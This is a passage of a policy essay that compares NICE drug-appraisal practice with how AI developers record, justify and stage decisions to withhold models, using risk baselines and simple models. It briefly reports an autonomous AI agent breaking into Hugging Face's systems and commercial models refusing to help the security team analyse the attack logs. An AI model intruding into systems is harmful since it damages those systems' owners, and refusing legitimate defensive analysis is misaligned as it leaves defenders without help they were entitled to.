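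A record should never list "not assessed" as "refused", because readers will assume that somebody examined the evidence and found it inadequate. To be reconsidered, a company that NICE has refused must answer the committee's reasons, whereas one that made no submission only has to promise a full one before NICE can restart the appraisal. Counting the 153 non-submissions on NICE's books as refusals would also distort its statistics, lowering its success rate from 85% to about 77%.

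However, a company that expects a refusal can avoid it by not making a submission, as Roche may have done. *What Is Driving the Increase in Terminated NICE Appraisals?* found that cost-effectiveness accounted for none of the terminations in the three years to 2010/11 but for 46% in the three years to 2025/26. NICE itself may also terminate an appraisal because the cost per QALY in the submission is very high, which is close to a refusal. So anyone who records a capability as "not assessed" should also record who stopped the assessment and how far it had got.

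An AI developer would use "not assessed" for a model it has never tested for, say, help with biological weapons. Readers could not conclude from that entry that the model is either dangerous or safe.

### Four axes for AI restrictions

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts the options for releasing an AI system on a single scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. The scale mixes timing ("gradual") with what people get ("downloadable"), so a developer could offer a model both gradually and through an API.

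*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists two kinds of staged release separately. A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish its weights later, or it can offer the same form of access to more users over time. A precise record of either kind needs at least three items: what is withheld, from whom and for how long. A fourth item covers use inside the company.

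The object is whatever the developer withholds, which may be a whole model, one feature, the model's access to tools, or its weights. Tool access should be recorded as a separate value because a model poses different risks when it can run programs than when it can only chat. The entry should also name the version, since developers keep changing their models.

The entry should identify the excluded users, the people who can't have the object, by a rule that an outsider could apply, such as "everyone except hospitals that have passed our security check". "Trusted partners" is too vague. The entry should also state any limit on what permitted users can use the object for, such as the one that confined Mythos Preview's partners to cybersecurity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting access mainly by purpose, with regulators in charge of the tiers.

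It would help to put a number on the exclusion, as the M-score does for medicines. An AI model has no licence from which to take P, the denominator in that formula, but a developer could use the number of customers of its previous general model instead. If 100 out of 100,000 organisations can use the new model, the score is 0.1%. A high score would not guarantee real access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also need the means to use what a developer releases, such as enough computing power to run a model from its weights.

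A restriction can be dated, conditional or indefinite. A dated restriction ends on a stated day unless the developer renews it, and a conditional one ends when a stated event occurs. A restriction with neither a stated day nor a stated event is indefinite, which doesn't mean permanent. Developers may be reluctant to write "indefinite", which is a good reason to require it. Phrases such as "expanding over time" would no longer be accepted as a duration.

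The record should state separately whether internal use is allowed, because people disagree about whether internal use counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, so a statement that a company has not deployed a model leaves it unclear whether its staff use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They note that companies often give their staff versions that will comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. If internal use is allowed, the record should also list which safeguards are switched off and what the system can access or change.

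### Three hard cases

| Case | Object | Excluded users | Duration | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 | Whole model | Everyone outside Anthropic | Indefinite | Allowed |
| Gemini 4 Argon after its wider release in October 2026 | One feature: help with hacking without the usual guardrails | Apparently everyone outside Google except vetted defenders | Apparently indefinite | Unclear |
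| A model on general sale whose weights may follow | Weights | Everyone outside the developer | Conditional | Allowed |

Anthropic used "Model 2" heavily but sold it to nobody. A single scale would class it as "fully closed", the same as a model that nobody had run since training, but the fourth axis distinguishes the two. By Kwon and Casper's definition, Anthropic had deployed "Model 2" and had decided only against deploying it to outsiders. The classification is the same whether the reason was danger or cost.

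An accurate record for Argon has two entries. The entry for the whole model closes on 13 October, when that restriction ended after 13 days. The entry for the defenders' version without hacking guardrails stays open, because that version is apparently still restricted.

The third case is hypothetical, and it is unclear whether it should be recorded at all. Many developers sell access to their models and never publish weights. They need only one standing statement of that policy, because a separate entry for each model would add no useful information. But a decision to withhold weights needs its own entry if the developer normally publishes them, or has promised to publish them once it is confident that the risk is minimal, because outsiders are then waiting for the weights.

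### Few categories or many

One reason to use few categories is that people make fewer mistakes when choosing between them. Darrow and colleagues checked the 64 decisions that NICE had labelled as optimised and found that one was mislabelled, because it matched the medicine's licence exactly. NICE made this error with a short list of labels, professional staff and a published manual. A busy AI company choosing from 30 labels would make more errors, and each label would cover too few decisions for anyone to learn much from the counts.

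Having more categories preserves differences that matter to the people affected, as what happened to "optimised" shows. The four axes are a compromise between preserving those differences and keeping the scheme easy to learn. Four objects, three durations and two answers on internal use give 24 combinations, before counting groups of users, but a reader has to learn only nine terms and can look up one axis without understanding the others.

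When a developer is tempted to add a value for an awkward case, a reasonable test is whether it would change what somebody is allowed to do. A separate "preview" label would usually be unnecessary, because the record already states which users are excluded and for how long. NICE's old distinction between "recommended" and "optimised" would pass the test, because it determines which patients can have the drug.

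## Justifying the decision against what happens otherwise

A developer that withholds a model can usually list many ways in which people could do harm with it. The list doesn't justify the decision, because some of that harm would happen anyway and the model would also have done some good. Suppose attackers would use a new model in 100 successful break-ins in the year after its release. The list would count all 100, but if attackers could carry out 80 of them with other tools, withholding the model prevents only 20. Suppose also that security teams would stop 30 other break-ins with the model and 18 without it. Withholding the model then allows 12 more of those break-ins to succeed, so the net benefit is eight fewer break-ins.

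A decision record has to compare outcomes with and without the restriction. The restriction is justified if the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it loses, with both measured against what people would otherwise do. In a NICE appraisal, the comparator provides this baseline.

NICE can count most benefits in QALYs, but AI developers have no common unit, so they can't simply subtract harms from benefits. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly assess each risk separately in their frameworks, and that nobody has settled how to combine, say, financial losses from hacking with discrimination or violations of privacy. Lost benefits are just as varied. A developer can still set out the harms and benefits side by side and explain why it thinks one outweighs the other.

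A developer that wants to deploy a system may write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommended that reviewers also read a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion. A decision to withhold a system likewise needs a written case for release, preferably by someone who didn't propose the restriction.

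### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised policymakers to centre their reasoning on it, and gave search engines as an example of an earlier technology whose risks society is used to. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, uses a similar test. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

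Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure for models whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps. For hacking, an analyst specifies who might attack whom and how, then estimates how often such attacks succeed without the model and how well existing defences work. The analyst then presents evidence of what the model adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to published research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

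Estimating the risk without the model takes substantial work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and has experts review each scenario. It then estimates the same scenario with language models included. The method works less well for loss of control over an AI system, which has no earlier rate to start from.

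The answer depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that developers could use, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own previous model, but a criminal might otherwise have used another company's model.

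If the baseline includes the latest AI models, it rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, ten models in a row that each raise the risk by 5% over what was already available would together raise it by 63%. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total risk of a catastrophe were 10%, that share would be 1% to 3%, which is hardly negligible.

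These are good objections to using marginal risk to justify release. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a capability still has to know what withholding it would achieve, and that requires a baseline that includes current models. If the baseline were the technology of 2023, withholding would appear to prevent harms that other models already make possible. The record should also give the risk relative to a fixed earlier date, so that readers can see how much total risk has risen.

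Some companies' policies take competitors' models into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this comparison reliably, because companies struggle to assess even their own models and know little about their competitors' safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. For example, if one chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis, a second chatbot that does the same will harm more people.

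Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect five days before the Mythos Preview card, set stricter conditions for this kind of argument. If marginal risk played a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic had to analyse its competitors and the benefits of continuing, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve the risk report. These requirements did not apply to a decision to hold a model back. That is understandable in a safety policy, but it means a company can withhold a model without ever assessing its benefits, even if it assesses benefits carefully before a release.

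### Whom does withholding delay?

Developers often defend a restriction as a way to gain time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine who has to wait, dividing the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's behaviour, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often with little money. Opportunistic attackers have few skills or resources and would act mainly if a capable model were easy to get.

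Each group's substitution rate, λ, measures how quickly its members find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

With a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period. After t years it is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the group has found one is therefore 1 − e^(−λt). Let q be the usefulness of the capability to that group. Under the restriction, the group's expected capability at time t is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). If the developer had released the model at the start, it would be the full q. Subtracting one from the other gives what release adds:

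gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

So release adds only what the group would otherwise still lack. The table applies the formula with q set to 1 for everyone and the rate set to zero for opportunistic attackers, on the assumption that they find no substitute.

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1 |
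| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |

After one year, release adds about 0.39 to the sophisticated adversaries' capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. The defenders gain more because they would have had to wait longer for a substitute. A developer that withholds the model for a year therefore takes more from the defenders than from the adversaries it fears most. Over three months the two gains differ little, because hardly anyone in either group would have found a substitute by then.

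Which side gains more from release depends on the numbers. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline uses a q of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the gap between their one-year gains, to about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

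### Why the defenders' larger gain doesn't settle the matter

The main reason for caution is in the table's last column, where opportunistic attackers gain almost everything from a release because they had almost no other way to get the capability. Commey weights each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces, then adds the harm from irreversible losses. Release is the better choice only if the defenders' weighted gain exceeds the attackers' weighted gain plus those losses.

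Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Opportunistic attackers are less skilled, so suppose they do a tenth as much harm with it. After a year, release brings 0.50 of protection and 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49 of harm, so it is slightly better than withholding. If opportunistic attackers do a fifth as much harm instead, the total harm rises to 0.59 and withholding is better. Nobody has measured these weights, and a modest change in one of them reverses the decision.

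Irreversible losses also count against release, because nobody can recall published weights. Withholding can cause irreversible losses too, for example if a hospital suffers an attack that a better-equipped security team would have prevented. In Commey's baseline, irreversibility counts as a loss only for open weights, but Commey also tests cases in which a controlled system causes serious losses, such as when the provider is compromised.

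A developer can also give defenders the model first and everyone else later. This creates a head start only if the defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability that a typical defender manages it is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, an average of about five months, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. Google's 13-day head start with Gemini 4 Argon would work about 8% of the time, although the guardrails on the public version may have delayed attackers for longer. A longer head start barely helps if defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. With a rate of 0.5 for defenders and 4 for adversaries, the probability is 11% after a year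 and never exceeds one in nine. Developers who promise defenders a head start should therefore record an estimate of how long defenders need to find, test and install repairs.

### The model's assumptions and results

Commey assumes that the developer can commit to a policy, that each group's substitution rate stays constant, that the groups find substitutes independently, and that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a released model immediately. None of these assumptions is quite true. When a rival publishes a strong model's weights, everyone's options improve on the same day, so a constant rate fits poorly. Downloaded weights may also be useless to a group without the right hardware. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run the model, more than a small hospital is likely to have.

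The full model compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At the baseline values, the head start does best, followed by open weights with safeguards. The best length for the head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

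Commey then varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%. It did best where opportunistic misuse was severe, coming first in 38.2% of combinations in the highest quarter of the misuse range and 2.5% in the lowest.

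Open weights with safeguards do well in the model, even though it assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards. The safeguards still deter many opportunistic attackers, who gain the most from a release. A developer shouldn't reject a safeguard merely because an expert could defeat it.

The four policies don't quite match most of the decisions developers made in 2026. Commey's category of controlled access covers any model that stays on the developer's servers, so it could include both Project Glasswing and an ordinary paid API. The formula for the gain from release still works for a choice between those two, but its term for irreversibility would be much smaller because the developer could still cut off access.

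There is little evidence for the rates. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. That suggests withholding a capability delays access to it by less than it used to. But the gap between two release dates doesn't show how long a criminal group takes to put a substitute to use, or how long a volunteer maintainer takes to get one.

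### The case against withholding

The best argument that withholding does harm is that it mostly affects people who obey the rules. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Commey reports that the company's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. The main cause of the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was testing with reduced safeguards. Withholding that model from the public did not protect Hugging Face from it, so a developer that keeps using a withheld model internally should not count harms from that use as avoided.

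One incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own ready for emergencies, which supports an exception rather than general release. After the US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported a similar complaint that the limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. A developer can partly address this complaint by giving more defenders access, but each addition makes it more likely that an account will end up with someone who misuses it.

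Withholding also concentrates access, because the developer's own staff and selected partners, often large organisations, get the best tools while their smaller competitors wait. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open weights lower barriers to entry and let communities in developing regions adapt models to their own languages and needs. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models with a commercial interest in the argument. Even so, it concedes that these benefits don't determine whether any particular model's weights should be published. API access would also provide some of them, but users couldn't run the model offline or keep sensitive data on their premises.

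The third loss is to research. Outside researchers can't check a developer's claims about a model they can't use, and Tse and colleagues point out that some work on alignment and on how models function internally requires the weights. Withholding a model can therefore be self-defeating if it slows the research that would make release safer. Developers could give selected researchers deep access in a secure environment, though Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to allow meaningful access without risking theft or misuse. Researchers who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to criticise it.

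There is some recent evidence on how much harm a release does, but it is hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in an earlier post that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model, because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability, had been available for over a month with little visible change. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

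A quiet month is not strong evidence that release was safe, because attackers need time to turn a flaw into a working operation. The October disclosures are not clear evidence of harm either, because defenders often find disclosed flaws first, and closed models can find flaws too. A developer that cites either period in a record should say how many actual attacks it knows of and what reason it has to think the attackers used a model like the one it is withholding.

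### What a justification must contain

Commey proposes that a developer write a release memorandum that names the period the decision covers, lists the groups affected, and gives each group's chance of having the capability with and without release. The memorandum would also include the evidence for how well each group turns the capability into harm or protection, and define what would reopen the decision. Commey suggests four triggers: the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, the discovery that people have removed the guardrails, and a failure to deploy promised protections.

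The memorandum is a good basis for justifying a restriction, but it concentrates on security and has no separate entry for other lost benefits or for milder restrictions that the developer considered. With those added, a justification should contain at least the following:

- **The alternative.** What each excluded group will use instead during the restriction, including models that competitors are likely to release in that time.
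- **The harm avoided.** Who would do the harm, how much of it the restriction prevents compared with that alternative, and the evidence for the estimate.
- **The benefit lost.** Who goes without the model, what they would have done with it, and how long they will wait. The developer's own lost or protected revenue belongs in a separate entry, because it is not a benefit to the public.
- **Losses that can't be reversed.** Any permanent damage that could follow from releasing the model or from withholding it.
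- **Milder options.** Why stronger filters, a larger group of vetted users or a shorter delay would not be enough.

Each entry can be a range or "unknown", as long as the developer explains why it still chose the restriction. A few sentences are enough for a two-week delay. If the developer extends the delay to six months, it should redo the estimates, because by then many of the people it wanted to keep from using the capability may have found a substitute.

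## Choosing between refusal, research-only use and conditional release when evidence is thin

A developer that tries to justify a restriction in this way will often have to record the harm avoided or the benefit lost as unknown. It can then refuse to release the model, allow its use only within a study, or release it on conditions while it collects the missing evidence. Appraisal bodies have been choosing between these options for more than 20 years, with mixed results.

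The first step is to separate treatments that are probably not worth their cost from treatments whose worth nobody knows yet. Suppose drugs A and B both cost an estimated £50,000 per QALY, well above NICE's usual range. Large trials of drug A put the true figure between £45,000 and £55,000. Drug B has had one small trial, and its true figure could be from £15,000 to £120,000. Another trial of drug A would waste money, because no likely result would change the decision. Drug B might turn out to be good value, so another trial of it could be worth paying for.

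Two of NICE's four types of recommendation express this difference. NICE says more research is needed on endoscopic duodenal mucosal resurfacing, a procedure on the lining of the gut, as a treatment for insulin resistance in type 2 diabetes, because it has potential but there isn't enough evidence for routine use. By contrast, NICE says doctors should not use a technique for removing carbon dioxide from the blood in patients with acute hypoxic respiratory failure. For a procedure, that wording means it doesn't work well enough or isn't safe enough.

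OpenAI's decision on Astra is like the one on drug B, because the company said only that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. Recording the model as "too dangerous to release" would have hidden that uncertainty. Readers need to know whether the developer thinks more evidence could change its decision. If it does, they can ask who is collecting that evidence.

### Is more evidence worth waiting for?

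Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, set out how a committee should choose. They are health economists, and some of them sat on NICE's committees at the time. Claxton and colleagues reduced their framework to a checklist of seven questions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Is the treatment likely to be cost-effective?
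2. Would approval commit large costs that nobody could recover?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could researchers still do it after approval?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve with time?
6. Would the research be worth more than it costs?
7. Would early approval be worth more than it costs?

Depending on the answers, a committee can approve the treatment, approve it with research alongside, confine it to research, or reject it. Claxton and colleagues left out "delay" because a committee can revise a rejection later.

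Whether more evidence is needed depends on how likely the committee is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. If a treatment has large, well-proven benefits and costs little more than current care, the committee has little doubt to resolve and should approve it straight away.

If the committee needs more evidence on whether a treatment works, it has to ask whether anyone could still collect that evidence after approval. Often they couldn't, because once the health service is paying for a drug, its manufacturer has little reason to fund another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to assign patients at random to go without it. The committee therefore has to weigh what today's patients would gain from early access against what future patients would gain from better evidence. For this reason, it may restrict a treatment to research even when the treatment is probably cost-effective.

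Some evidence, however, comes only from wide use. A rare side effect may not appear until thousands of people have taken a drug. Claxton and colleagues would even approve a treatment that is probably not cost-effective if research on it is impossible without approval and is worth more than the health lost in the meantime. They expect such cases to be uncommon.

Releasing an AI capability can give developers some evidence and prevent them from collecting other evidence. Millions of users will find jailbreaks that a team of testers missed. But to learn whether early access helps defenders repair software faster, a developer needs a comparison group without access, which won't exist after a general release.

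Irrecoverable costs are a reason to wait even if research could continue after approval. Suppose a hospital buys a £1 million machine that should treat 1,000 patients a year for ten years. An appraisal would normally count this as £100 per patient. If new evidence leads NICE to withdraw its approval after two years, the machine will have cost £500 per patient. Staff training is also an irrecoverable cost, and the treatment itself can be one if it costs a lot at the start and improves patients' health only slowly. If patients can safely wait, restricting the treatment to research avoids the commitment until the results are in.

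Other uncertainties may resolve without any research. A drug's price may be about to fall, or a better drug may arrive before a trial ends, and the trial would then have little value. This matters even more in AI, where a competitor may release a similar model within months. A developer planning a six-month study should estimate how likely the question is to still matter when the study ends.

A lower price can sometimes move a treatment from research-only use to approval. But Claxton and colleagues point out that even a free treatment may warrant rejection or further research if there is substantial doubt about whether it works or how much harm it does.

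### How NICE used research recommendations

*When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies within a programme* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013), by the same research team, examines how NICE had made these decisions. Most of the counts here come from the longer report by Claxton and colleagues. NICE had completed 184 appraisals by January 2010, and its final guidance included a research recommendation in 29 of them (16%). In 25 of those, it allowed the treatment only in research, and in four it approved the treatment with research alongside. Draft guidance included a research recommendation 31 times, and 11 appraisals lost theirs before the final version.

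NICE's recommendation depended largely on the kind of uncertainty. In 19 of the 29 cases, the committee wanted better evidence that the treatment worked compared with the alternatives, and nearly all of these were research-only. In most approvals with research, and some research-only decisions, it wanted evidence on long-term outcomes and side effects. This makes sense because a fair comparison usually requires a randomised trial, whereas doctors can record long-term outcomes during ordinary care. For example, when NICE approved etanercept and infliximab for rheumatoid arthritis, it told doctors to enter consenting patients in a national register and report on them every six months.

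Expected value for money also mattered. The committees did not consider the treatment cost-effective in 23 of the 25 research-only cases, compared with one of the four approvals with research. The other two research-only cases were a new method of cervical screening and computerised cognitive behavioural therapy. Both probably offered good value, but NICE asked for pilot projects before the NHS introduced them. Claxton and colleagues suspect that the costs of training and new infrastructure were part of the reason.

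They could only suspect it, because none of the 29 documents discussed costs that the NHS could not recover. The committees also did not report weighing the cost of the research against its benefits. They described what they didn't know but rarely explained why a study was the right response or how likely the study was to happen.

The number of research recommendations fell sharply after 2006, when NICE introduced a faster process for appraising single treatments. Only one of the 29 recommendations came from that process. Claxton and colleagues suggest that NICE had begun to expect companies to prove their case, that discounts offered an alternative to recommending research, and that funding for the studies had proved hard to find.

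NICE has no research budget, so a research-only decision can turn into what critics call a "polite no". One committee avoided this with the cancer drug bortezomib. Its draft guidance allowed the drug in clinical studies, but the committee removed that option from the final draft because nobody was planning any. The resulting refusal was more useful to the manufacturer than permission to take part in studies that did not exist. NICE later approved bortezomib after the manufacturer offered a discount scheme.

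NICE has published four tests to prevent research-only recommendations from being used as polite refusals. The treatment must have a reasonable prospect of being cost-effective, and the research must be able to inform future guidance, be feasible in practice, and be worth its cost. NICE's early decision, in 2000, to confine keyhole surgery for colorectal cancer to a randomised trial met all four. The Medical Research Council ran a trial, and in 2006 NICE recommended the surgery because of the new evidence.

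By the time of the review by Claxton and colleagues, NICE had reconsidered 10 of the 29 recommendations. In the seven cases with new evidence, NICE lifted the restriction in four, kept it in two, and allowed some products but not others in one. There was no new evidence on effectiveness in the other three. NICE kept the restriction in one of these, narrowed the permitted research in another, and dropped the restriction in the last, partly because demand for the drug in that use had fallen. These results may overstate how often new evidence appears, because NICE may postpone a review if no study has appeared.

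An AI developer that withholds a model "pending further research" should have to pass similar tests. Unless the record names a study, the people who will run it and its funder, the entry should read "refused".

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much evidence can be worth. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to make a model generally available for the ten months before its successor arrives. If the safeguards hold, the release is worth +50 in some common unit of benefit and harm. If they fail, it is worth −150. Not releasing the model is worth 0. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the safeguards will hold, so on average releasing now is worth:

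0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−150) = 40 − 30 = 10

That is better than refusing. But suppose the developer could find out for certain beforehand. It would release the model only if the safeguards worked, and would get:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40

Economists call the difference of 30 the expected value of perfect information. It is the most that any evidence about the safeguards could be worth to the developer.

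If a perfect test takes one month, the developer loses a tenth of the benefit, so testing first is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. This is far better than releasing immediately, and testing first would be the better choice as long as the test took less than seven and a half months.

Now suppose that the developer can monitor the model after release and withdraw it if the safeguards fail, losing only 10 instead of 150. Releasing with monitoring is worth:

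0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−10) = 40 − 2 = 38

This narrowly beats testing first, because if the safeguards hold, users get the full ten months.

| Option | Model that the developer can withdraw at a loss of 10 | Model that nobody can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Release now without monitoring | 10 | 10 |
| Test first, release if it passes | 36 | 36 |
| Release now, withdraw if the safeguards fail | 38 | Impossible |

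The example also shows why a release that is probably not worthwhile can still be worth testing. If the safeguards had a 70% chance of holding, releasing now would be worth −10, and a developer that considered only release or refusal would refuse. Testing first would be worth 0.9 × 35 = 31.5. If the chance were 2%, testing first would be worth only 0.9, which might not cover the cost of the test. Refusing without further research would then be reasonable.

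The example depends on several strong assumptions. It measures benefits and harms in one unit, which AI developers don't have. It treats the 80% as reliable and compares options only by their average outcomes, although a developer may want to give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe. It also assumes that benefits arrive evenly over the ten months, that the test's only drawback is the delay, that its result is never wrong, and that monitoring catches every failure early.

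Monitoring is ahead by so little that modest errors would reverse the result. The developer should test first if the loss before withdrawal is more than 20, or if monitoring catches fewer than about 93% of failures and the rest cause the full loss of 150. The case for testing before an irreversible release is less sensitive to such errors. Suppose the test misses one in five sets of faulty safeguards, and each one missed causes the full loss of 150. Testing first is then worth 36 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 150 = 30, still three times the value of releasing immediately.

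A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, can fit the middle column of the table. The developer can see how people use the model and cut off access, but can't take back what it has already given them, such as a working attack on a hospital's software. A loss of only 10 is plausible if the harm builds up slowly, as with fraud. If a single use could be catastrophic, as with help towards a biological weapon, the right-hand column is the safer guide even for a hosted model.

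Downloadable weights always belong in the right-hand column. A developer may learn from news reports that people are misusing them but can do little to stop them, so it should collect its evidence before publishing the weights. It could get some of that evidence by hosting the model for some months first. However, people who download weights can remove the safeguards, so a good record on the developer's servers is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere.

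### How managed access works

Managed access is the health service's equivalent of releasing an AI capability with monitoring. According to NICE's *Managed access*, NICE staff first consider whether collecting more evidence could resolve the main uncertainties within a defined period without overburdening patients or hospitals. If NICE recommends managed access, NHS England and the company draw up a two-part, time-limited agreement.

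The data collection agreement specifies which patients can have the medicine, what evidence to collect and analyse, and who is responsible for each task. It should last only as long as needed to collect enough evidence, up to five years. The commercial agreement sets the price, which should protect taxpayers while the medicine's value is uncertain. NHS England's *Innovative Medicines Fund* adds that the company pays for processing and analysing the data. The Innovative Medicines Fund covers non-cancer treatments, while the Cancer Drugs Fund, in its current form since 2016, covers cancer drugs. Each fund has £340 million a year.

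While the agreement runs, oversight groups regularly check whether enough reliable data are coming in and discuss any safety problems. The groups may include clinicians, patient organisations and the company. When data collection ends, the results go to NICE along with any other relevant evidence, as NHS England's *The Innovative Medicines Fund* (2022) explains. NICE must then decide whether the NHS should use the medicine routinely.

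Roche's drug atezolizumab went through the whole process as an additional treatment for early lung cancer. Wodenitscharow, a Roche employee, reports in *CDF or CDFoe* that it entered managed access in September 2022 and that data collection finished in August 2024. NICE fast-tracked the decision but still took another ten months, recommending the drug in June 2025.

AI developers already do some of this informally. Google adjusted Gemini 4 Argon's guardrails using feedback from its early testers, and OpenAI ran small trials of Voice Engine. These restricted releases had no published list of questions to answer and no date on which the company would have to decide.

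### What happened to drugs leaving the Cancer Drugs Fund

Most drugs that have left the Cancer Drugs Fund have gone into routine use. *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements in the Cancer Drugs Fund* (Trigg, Barnish and colleagues, 2023) reports that NICE had reviewed 26 by December 2020 and recommended 22. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir) reports that NICE recommended 23 of the 24 it reviewed between February 2022 and March 2025, five of them for a narrower group of patients than before. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months, and the process often took longer than planned.

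This could mean that NICE chose good drugs for the fund, or that it is reluctant to refuse them afterwards. Afsardeir found that the companies' estimates of the health gain were similar at entry and exit, which supports the first explanation. But these were the companies' own estimates, and other evidence suggests that many drugs passed with important questions unanswered. In November 2026 Okediji, Austin and colleagues, who work at NICE, gave preliminary results for 12 randomly chosen reviews in *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*. Of 30 uncertainties that the agreements had named, managed access had resolved 37%, partly resolved 17% and left 47% unresolved.

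NICE can approve a drug despite such gaps if the price is low enough. Trigg and colleagues note that companies may offer a larger discount when a drug leaves the fund, to compensate for the remaining uncertainty. An earlier study of 29 cancer appraisals, *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, found that funding decisions depended on the expected cost per QALY rather than on how uncertain the evidence was.

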